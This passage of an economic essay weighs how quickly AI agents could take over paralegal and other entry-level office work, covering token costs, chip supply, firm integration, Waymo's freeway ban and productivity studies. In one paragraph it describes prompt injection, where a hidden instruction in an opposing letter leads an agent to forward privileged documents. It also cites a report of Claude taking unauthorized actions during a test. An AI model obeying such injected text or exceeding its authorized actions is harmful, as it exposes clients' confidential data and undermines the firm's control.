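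The evidence that the model itself has to change is stronger, at least for software and games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's own scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Astra's score in that plain scaffold was higher than Sol's with both improved settings, though the two were tested on different sets of games. Liu and Han cite figures from Agents' Last Exam in which scores span 4.9 points across five scaffolds for one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. They also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold nearly doubled a fixed model's token use without significantly improving its score.

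More inference compute cannot fully replace a better model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute, and performance eventually levels off as inference compute increases.

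None of these comparisons tests integration with a real firm, because every scaffold gets the same files and instructions. Access to old cases, emails and the lawyer's past corrections could help an AI paralegal much more than switching coding scaffolds. Epoch AI's test comes closest to checking this, and the models in it still fell short mainly on judgement. Better integration would probably let current models take over more of a paralegal's tasks, especially drafting and document review, but it is much less likely to make them good enough for the whole job.

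## What AI labour costs and how much of it could be supplied

A system that could write a paralegal's memos would still replace few paralegals if it cost more than they do, or if there were too few chips to run it.

### The price of a five-hour memo

AI companies charge for their models by the token, and the tokens a model writes (output) cost more than the tokens it reads (input). Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also sells a mode that is 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

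A 3,000-word memo is about 4,000 tokens, which cost 16 cents as output. Almost all the cost comes from what the agent reads and writes while producing it. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each one ends with a conversation of 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 5 million tokens as input in total. With 200 steps, the total is about 20 million.

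AI companies store a model's intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again, and they charge much less for input that is already cached. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that more than 95% of the input in its test of coding agents came from the cache.

Suppose an agent works for four hours on a legal memo that takes a paralegal five. At 35 tokens a second, it writes about half a million tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes agents read 25 tokens for each one they write, and that 80% of the input is cached. The example also assumes cached input costs a tenth of the normal price.

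| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2.5 million | $8 | $20 |
| Cached input | 10 million | $0.80 | $8 |
| Output | 0.5 million | $40 | $20 |
| Total | 13 million | | $48 |

The same run would cost $120 without a cache and about $35 with 95% of the input cached. At $48, the agent costs $12 an hour, twice the $6 an hour that Latent Space's testers reported for GPT-6 Astra. Their figure matches the price of the output tokens alone.

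A paralegal who costs $40 an hour would write the memo for $200. Some of the agent's memos will be unusable, so the fair comparison is with the agent's cost per accepted memo, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

| Success rate | Cost of each accepted memo |
|---|---|
| 100% | $48 |
| 80% | $60 |
| 50% | $96 |
| 24% | $200 |

The agent is therefore cheaper than the paralegal if it succeeds more than about a quarter of the time. This assumes failures are random, so that retrying eventually works. It also leaves out the cost of checking the work, which in GDPval was far larger than the cost of running the model.

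The token count is also a guess. It is high for a memo, though not for an agent's work. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month and estimates that this came to about a million output tokens per employee per day.

### Cheaper models and bigger bills

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured how the cost of reaching a given score has changed on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

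The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

Other measures of price have fallen much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated the price per token of a given level of ability across all the models on sale, not just the cheapest. It fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The whole decline came from more capable models being released at similar prices. The average list price rose by about 7% a year, and the price of a given level of ability showed no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

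The two results measure different things, so both could be right. A benchmark question gets cheaper when tokens cost less or when a model needs fewer of them. Among models above a fixed level of ability, Zhu found that the lowest price per token fell by 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. This is much less than a 13-fold decline, so if Roodman's figure is correct, much of the decline probably came from using fewer tokens. Zhu also did not establish a decline in the price per completed task, but this is weak evidence against Roodman because the token data were limited. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set Epoch AI's lowest prices.

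The average price buyers pay has fallen least of all. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the price of a given quality fell by about 70% a year, but the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17%. Buyers got most of the benefit as better models rather than lower prices. At constant prices for quality, the average token they bought would have cost 2.8 times as much as the previous year's (0.83/0.30).

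Spending per task can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If a firm pays 17% less per token but its agents run longer and use five times as many tokens per task, each task costs about four times as much. Agents already account for most use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, with 7.3 trillion tokens compared with 1.4 trillion for people (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*).

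Firms also have a good reason to pay for a stronger model, because their staff would have fewer failed drafts to read. By Epoch AI's figures, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 would process the memo's tokens for about $6. If it succeeded 10% of the time, each good memo would cost $60, the same as with Fable 5.2 at an 80% success rate, but somebody would have to read ten drafts, on average, to find a good one.

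A stronger model may add nothing on easier work. Kan and colleagues think Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. Anthropic advises customers to use the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 for most tasks, Haiku 5.5 for simple sorting in large volumes, and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects.

The best model can be poor value even when it is much cheaper than a person. A paralegal's five-minute review of a document costs $3.33. Fable 5.2 could read 5,000 tokens and write 500 for 6 cents. A model at a tenth of Fable's price would save about $540 per 10,000 documents, so the firm has to decide whether Fable's greater accuracy is worth that much. It probably is if a mistake could reveal a privileged letter, but probably not if the task is to sort emails by date.

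### Chips, memory and electricity

An AI system needs a small share of one machine for an afternoon to write a memo. Replacing a large part of the workforce with AI would require millions of chips, memory for them, and data centres with enough electricity.

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Power capacity must also grow, but more slowly, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the later figure is enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the same period.

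Agents make especially heavy use of memory. A model can process all its input in parallel, but it writes one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to fetch the cached conversation from memory. The longer the conversation, the fewer agents a chip can serve at an acceptable speed. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could write if they all ran Kimi K2.6. They could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is typical of a long coding session.

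The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li's measure of capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Only some of this capacity is available for work, because AI companies use the same chips to train new models and do research. OpenAI also has around a billion users to serve. If a company keeps half its chips for training, it can run half as many agents.

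### How many agents could run at once?

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could support. It has three steps:

1. Project the shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that limits the production of AI chips.
2. Convert the memory into a number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300.
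3. Multiply by the number of agents that one such chip can run at the same time.

An agent here is one continuously running session of a model. It works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people with 40-hour weeks. The first two columns of figures below come from Li and Bye and from Stewart (2026), in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, except for the upper figure for workers in the Fable 5 row, which is 60 million times 4.2. The last column applies if only a fifth of the chips run agents for customers, a share that Li and Bye call conservative.

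| Model | Agents at once | Full-time workers with the same hours | The same, with a fifth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30–60 million | 140–250 million | 28–50 million |
| Full range for frontier models | 30–170 million | 140–720 million | 28–144 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 1.6 billion |

The often-quoted figure of nearly 2 billion agents therefore depends on running a cheap model on every chip. With Fable 5 on a fifth of the chips, AI labour worldwide would total at most half the hours worked by the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the US.

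Hours are also a poor measure of work done. In the memo example, an agent that succeeds half the time needs eight hours of running for each accepted memo. Running nonstop, it would produce 21 a week, while a paralegal who wrote nothing else would produce eight. The agent would therefore match 2.6 paralegals at memo-writing, rather than the 4.2 suggested by hours alone. A faster agent would match more, and one that failed every time would produce nothing however long it ran. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Epoch AI similarly warned that an earlier estimate of 7 million digital workers did not mean 7 million people were about to lose their jobs, because AI could not do all their tasks.

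The estimate could be too high for the end of 2027 if data centres are not ready for the chips. It could also be too low, since it uses current models and leaves out chips shipped before 2025.

Demand is even harder to predict. Li and Bye calculate that selling a fifth of the computing power at current prices would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, prices will fall or many of the agents will go unused.

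### Who gets AI labour in a shortage

Epoch AI's May 2026 article on a compute crunch points towards a shortage instead. It estimated that the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people used was growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would rise 2.9-fold a year. Even if supply had been five times demand at the end of 2025, demand would catch up in about a year and a half, or in about two years if capacity keeps growing at Li's newer rate of 4.6-fold a year.

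The demand figures are rough, partly because they draw on Google's token counts, which mix large and small models, and demand would grow more slowly if prices rose. Still, Anthropic has already reduced quotas at peak hours. Building faster would be difficult because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading companies have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue indefinitely.

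In a shortage, the price of tokens rises until some buyers stop buying, so AI labour goes to the tasks that are worth most per unit of computing power. The table shows what would happen to three tasks if Fable 5.2's price quadrupled. The programmer is assumed to cost $100 an hour, and the programming task to use as many tokens as the memo. Both tasks succeed 80% of the time.

| Task | Cost of a person | AI cost now | AI cost at four times the price | Wages saved now per dollar of AI |
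|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing one document | $3.33 | $0.06 | $0.24 | $56 |
| Five hours of programming | $500 | $60 | $240 | $8.30 |
| A five-hour legal memo | $200 | $60 | $240 | $3.30 |

The firm would have a paralegal write the memos again but keep using AI for programming and document review. A task is more attractive to automate if it is highly paid or if the AI can do it in a short run with few tokens. A shortage would therefore give some protection to modestly paid people whose tasks need long agent runs, including many of the entry-level workers in Amodei's forecast, but not to those who mainly do quick, repetitive checks.

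AI companies would also bid for the same chips for their research. If they expected to earn more from developing a better model than from selling another hour of legal work, customers would get less AI labour than all the chips could supply.

### Will falling prices remove the limit?

The opposing view is that such a shortage would not last, because each task needs less computing power every year. Epoch AI itself expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best soon, so ordinary users would keep access to today's capabilities even if the largest models became expensive.

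How soon this would happen depends on which price trend applies. The table starts from $60 for an accepted memo and holds the quality fixed.

| Fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Roodman) | $4.60 | $0.36 |
| 4.7-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, for older levels of performance) | $12.80 | $2.70 |
| 40% a year (Zhu) | $36 | $22 |

One year's decline on either of the first two trends would more than offset a fourfold rise in price, but on the third trend, offsetting it would take nearly three years.

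The faster trends come from exam questions and games, which may be a poor guide to office work. A reader commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye argues that the full cost of open-ended work also includes retries and human approval, and would fall much more slowly. Cheaper tokens don't always mean a task uses less computing power. Part of the fall in price may come from companies no longer charging a premium for a new model or, as another reader suggests, from investors subsidising users, and neither lets the same chips run more agents.

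Even so, a chip shortage seems unlikely to last long for tasks that current models already do well. Epoch AI estimates that the chips that could run 30–60 million copies of Fable 5 could run at least 30 times as many copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A cheap model that became good enough for legal memos would therefore relieve most of the shortage. The shortage would last longer for work that even the best models cannot yet do to an employer's standard. The first models that can do this work will probably be large and expensive to run, and the firms that want them will compete for the same chips.

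## What firms need before they hand work over to AI

A model that writes legal memos cheaply and well is still useless to a law firm that cannot let it see the case file. Employers meet such conditions for a new paralegal almost without noticing. She gets a login, signs a confidentiality agreement, learns from colleagues what the handbook leaves out, and has her mistakes covered by the firm's insurance. Somebody has to arrange all of this deliberately for an AI system.

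### What a firm has to arrange

An agent doing a paralegal's work needs access to the firm's email, its client records and an account on the court's website. More access lets the agent do more of the work, but it also makes the agent's mistakes more dangerous. Attackers can exploit that access too, because the agent reads text written by strangers. A letter from the other side could contain a hidden instruction to forward privileged documents, and the agent might follow it as if it came from the lawyer. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The firm can limit the agent to one case at a time, or have a person approve anything it sends out, but each restriction means people have to do some of the work.

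Such controls are hard to get right even for AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the models were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test, and that one incident involved a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which a small law firm doesn't have the staff to do.

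Unwritten knowledge costs money to write down, and the people who have it are usually busy and expensive. Suppose a lawyer who bills $300 an hour spends 40 hours explaining how the firm likes its memos, at a cost of $12,000. At an 80% success rate, an accepted AI memo costs $60 and a paralegal's costs $200, so the firm saves $140 per memo before the cost of checking. It recovers the $12,000 after 86 memos. That would take about five months for the firm with four paralegals if each writes one memo a week, but only days for a large firm.

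Firms also need people who can check the results, and people mostly learn to check legal work by doing it. Stanford HAI notes recent evidence that heavy reliance on AI may slow the development of skills. A firm that stops training paralegals could therefore save money for several years but end up with fewer staff who can spot a bad memo.

Firms also need to know who pays when a mistake harms a client. A lawyer answers for a paralegal's mistake. If an AI system makes the mistake, the firm may blame the company that sold the software, which may blame the model's developer, and suppliers' contracts often limit what they will pay. The law also reserves some acts for licensed people. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing for a represented client and, by signing, vouches for its contents. This rule protects lawyers' jobs more than paralegals', since paralegals could never sign those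 filings.

Finally, faster work on one task may not make the whole job much faster. If a case takes 30 working days, with three spent on the paralegal's drafting and the rest on waiting for the client, the lawyer and the court, instant drafting shortens it by only 10%. To save more time, the firm has to change how the lawyer works too, for instance by having her review drafts every day instead of on Fridays.

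### Waymo's record and California's ban

Driving is a useful case because Waymo's system already does the whole task without a human at the wheel and has a long public record. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles driven this way up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 840 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance.

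This is the company's own analysis, but an independent one found broadly similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded US research institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. For all crashes a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than people's, though the sample was small.

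On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market.

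The ban conflicts with the safety record less than it seems to. The human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison exclude freeways, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about the roads where the ban applies. Crash rates also leave out cases where a car drives among road workers without hitting anyone. The department was also reacting to a pattern, since similar incidents had occurred in May. After the ban, Waymo issued recalls because some of its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026).

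Waymo's cars also share their software, so if one strays into a work zone, every other Waymo might do the same in the same place. It therefore makes sense to restrict the whole fleet, whereas the police can deal with a human driver individually. Similarly, if an AI paralegal leaked a privileged letter at one firm, a regulator or an insurer might stop thousands of firms from using the same model until the developer had fixed the fault.

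The strongest argument against bans of this kind is that they may lead to more deaths. In July, months before California acted, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association argued that data over millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video" (Smart Cities Dive). If Waymo's safety advantage is as large on freeways as on city streets, sending its passengers back to human drivers will cause injuries. But Waymo's published comparison can't establish whether it is that large. Waymo also says that its crash statistics aren't meant to establish that its cars are safe enough, and it relies on a separate safety case for that.

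Forecasts of AI labour can't assume that regulators will allow a system to do a job because it outperforms the average human. Regulators can allow it in some conditions and not others, as California still allows Waymo on city streets, and they can change their decisions within a week. An employer therefore needs a fallback. Waymo kept testing on freeways by putting trained specialists behind the wheel, but a firm that had dismissed all its paralegals would have more trouble getting them back.

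### Does AI speed up real work?

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers. They chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February.

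| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time with AI for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Both new intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these estimates. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

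Suppose a programmer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. The ten tasks take 80 hours without AI and 40 with it. If the programmer submits only the five-hour tasks to a trial, the trial will find a saving of 10%, when the saving across all ten is 50%.

Asking people directly avoids this problem but relies on them to judge their own speed, which programmers got wrong in 2025. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding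 that AI slowed programmers down. The trial studied different people and measured speed rather than value, but the mismatch is a reason to discount the larger figures.

In studies collected by Stanford HAI, AI raised marketing output by 50%, programmers' productivity by 26% and customer support staff's productivity by 14–15%, but it helped less with tasks that take deeper reasoning. These gains are respectable for a new tool, but far below the tenfold increase Amodei mentioned in May.

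The heaviest users show signs of much larger gains. Epoch AI examined public contributions to OpenAI's Codex and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. If the estimates are right, AI must have done much of that work, since no one could do it by hand in a day. But this wasn't a trial, and the people who build a coding agent are presumably among the best at using it.

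### Using AI and delegating to it

Surveys of whether firms use AI are a poor measure of how much work they have handed over to it. In 2025, 70% of the organisations in Stanford HAI's figures used generative AI in at least one business function, but few had deployed agents. A firm counts towards the 70% even if it only uses a chatbot to suggest marketing slogans.

Figures for individuals have the same weakness. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, yet the US figure was only 28.3%. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which combines several surveys, finds that use has generally risen, though some recent surveys show it falling at work. Respondents at firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia expected to use more of every kind of AI over the next three years except text generation.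 This may be because most firms that want a writing tool already have one.

Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring delegation. For each occupation, it sorts people's use of Claude into automation, where the user hands over the whole task, and augmentation, where the user works on it with the model. The Stanford lab uses these categories to study employment because people in two occupations can use AI equally often but in very different ways.

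The index can count a task as automated even if a person did part of it. If a lawyer asks Claude for a complete memo and then spends an hour correcting it, the index still counts the task as delegated. The index also covers only how people use Claude, so it can't show what share of all legal memos AI writes. To measure that, researchers would need to follow finished work through firms and record who or what worked on it. They couldn't rely on agents' heavy token use instead, because a few software companies can account for much of that use.

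### Models that firms cannot buy

Employers often can't use the best existing model, though a forecaster may also assume they can. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the public version had filters that blocked high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains that Anthropic considered Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, too great a cyber risk to release publicly. The US government restricted even Fable 5 within days. The week before, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

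Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Fable 5.2, released earlier that month, remains on sale. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

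A delay of a month or two hardly affects a forecast that runs to 2030, but an open-ended pause could matter a lot if the developer of the first model good enough to replace a paralegal won't sell it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and would like AI research to pause as soon as possible. If governments adopted that view, job losses from future models could come years later than we would expect from the models' abilities. Competition shortens such delays, since a firm that can't buy from Anthropic can buy from OpenAI or download a Chinese model that is a few months behind.

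Filters affect some occupations far more than others. They can make a public model nearly useless to a security analyst who tests attacks, but they rarely block anything a paralegal needs.

### Decades, or the time it takes to hire someone?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the building and the jobs around this, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations, habits and laws to slow AI's spread in a similar way, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, Amodei's forecast would fail even if a model that could do every entry-level office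 job were released tomorrow.

Firms have to do a lot of work to fit a chatbot into their processes, but they already know how to take on a remote employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" is an AI system that could read the handbook, ask colleagues questions and use ordinary software, so it would need little more preparation from the firm than a new remote employee does. He therefore thought that many firms might get little from weaker systems and then adopt the drop-in worker quickly, so the economic effect could be sudden.

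Waymo is a partial test of this argument because it is close to a drop-in replacement for a human driver, using existing roads and signs. The project began in 2009, opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now runs in 15 metropolitan areas. For the first eleven years, the main obstacle was getting the technology to work, which is consistent with Aschenbrenner's argument. The next six years are better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the system could already drive but still spread city by city. However, Waymo needs a car for every driver it replaces, and its mistakes can kill people. Software that writes memos has neither constraint, so AI could spread much faster in office work.

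Narayanan and Kapoor can attribute the low use of agents in 2025 to slow organisations, but that year's models also weren't good enough to do most jobs, and even this year's best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The low use is therefore consistent with both views, which make different predictions only for work that AI can already do to the required standard.

| What to observe | If reorganisation sets the pace | If ability sets the pace |
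|---|---|---|
| Time between a model meeting the standard for a task and ordinary firms delegating it | Many years | Months |
| New firms compared with old ones using the same model | New firms delegate far more | Little difference |
| Delegation after a much better model comes out | Keeps rising slowly | Jumps within a year, with few changes to procedures |
| Spending on consultants and custom software for each task handed over | Stays high | Falls sharply |

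The comparison between new and old firms is probably the most useful, because both can use the same AI models. Researchers would have to compare firms in the same business, since many new firms are software companies, where AI is strongest. They should also look separately at licensed work. If delegation spread quickly among bookkeepers but not among auditors, whose signature the law requires, the obstacle would be the legal requirement rather than the need to reorganise.

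Epoch AI partly automated its basic charts soon after a model could make them, which fits the faster view. But Epoch is a small institute that studies AI, and charts are easy to check.

Junior jobs are likely to disappear faster than history or Waymo suggests. A lawyer already reviews the paralegal's work, signs the filings and answers to the client, so a firm that replaces the paralegal with an AI system can keep those arrangements. To replace the lawyer, it would have to find someone else to check the work, sign the filings and take the blame. The conditions outside the model therefore protect senior staff more than the entry-level workers in Amodei's forecast.

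## How automated tasks turn into lost jobs, or fail to

A law firm that lets AI write its memos may end up with fewer paralegals, the same number, or more, depending on how much extra business the savings bring in and what other work the paralegals do.

### What automation takes away and gives back

Economists usually study this question with a task model, in which making any product requires a set of tasks and each task goes to people or to machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the best-known version. Machines take over tasks that people did, which is called the displacement effect. But production also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of the product or have money left for other things, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. Finally, the reinstatement effect adds new tasks that people do better than machines, such as checking an AI system's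 work.

The number of jobs depends on which effects are stronger, and they need not balance. Using US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly.

Workers fare worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than a person. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". If an AI memo cost $190 and a paralegal's cost $200, a firm would have reason to switch, but its prices would hardly fall and it would win almost no new business. If the AI memo cost $60, the paralegal would still lose the task, but the firm could cut its prices much more.

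Whether lower prices save jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by aleximas, explains the usual rule that firms hire more people if the elasticity is above one and fewer if it is below one.

However, the rule holds only if the automated occupation's pay makes up the whole price. Suppose AI does half the work of the firm's four paralegals for free. If their pay made up the whole price of a case, the price would halve, and with an elasticity of one the firm would get twice as many cases and keep all four. But if their pay is only 20% of the price, the price falls by 10%. With the same elasticity, the firm gets 11% more cases, which is enough work for 2.2 paralegals. To keep all four, the firm would need a 10% discount to double its business, which is very unlikely. The extra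 cases also create more work for the firm's lawyers, whose tasks AI hasn't automated in this example.

### Acemoglu's estimate, one factor at a time

Economists can also use the task model to estimate effects on the whole economy. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) estimated how much AI would raise US productivity over ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain is roughly the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving there. If AI cuts the cost of an activity by 10%, and that activity is 5% of the economy, productivity rises by about 0.5%.

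| Input | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs on it | 27% | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of total costs | About 53% | 0.66% |

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He then lowered the figure to 0.53%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn and later gains would come from harder ones.

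With four numbers multiplied together, modest changes in each have a large combined effect.

| Change to the inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| 40% of work is exposed | 1.3% |
| 80% of exposed work is worth automating | 2.3% |
| The saving in labour costs is 54% | 1.3% |
| All three | 9.2% |

Acemoglu's inputs now look low. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the 27% from experiments with writing and customer support assistants that are now several generations old. In the memo example, AI saves 70% of the cost, before counting the cost of checking. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that Aghion and Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's empirical choices in 2024 and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his.

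The third line of the first table implies that employers would save about 1.2% of their labour over a decade, or 17% with all three changes. These figures do not show how many people would become unemployed, or for how long, because Hulten's theorem assumes that the people whose time AI saves go on to do something else of value. The 0.66% estimate also covers only savings on work that people already do, so it would not include a new drug that AI discovered.

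### Why the last fifth matters so much

If AI makes 80% of a process instant and free, the process can become at most five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as it did before. When a share *s* of the time disappears, the limit is

1/(1 − *s*)

Output also has to grow by this factor to keep everyone employed, as in the firm with four paralegals. Under the formula, the last few tasks make a large difference. Going from no automation to 80% makes the process five times as fast, and going from 80% to 99% makes it 20 times as fast again.

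The economists' version allows for some substitution between tasks. A restaurant with excellent food can get away with slower service, but not with no service. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and Jones and Tonetti call the tasks weak links. They calculate what happens to GDP if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

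new GDP / old GDP = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the tasks' share of total costs rather than of time. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, and the formula is the same as before. The table shows their results for software, which is about 2% of GDP, and for all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP.

| σ | Gain from automating software | Gain from automating all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
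| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti mostly use a σ of 0.3, at which infinitely good and free cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. The gain is surprisingly small partly because the calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the cognitive work add nothing to output afterwards. The gain would be larger if they retrained as nurses and electricians, so its size depends a good deal on how quickly people can change occupation.

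History gives the idea some support. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that at least 87% of US business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost if machines had kept improving at their old tasks but had taken on no new ones. This figure is shaky, because they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated, an approach they call "heroic", and because the estimate drops to 57% if σ is 0.1.

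Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future depend heavily on whether some tasks can never be automated. If 3% of tasks can't be, machines' output becomes so plentiful that it is worth almost nothing, and in the very long run all income goes to workers. If machines can eventually do every task, all income goes to the machines' owners. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night as examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades.

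The same model also gives very different timelines under different assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (dominiccoey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Optimists can accept the formula and still expect AI to remove weak links much faster than earlier machines did.

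### What the remaining tasks are worth

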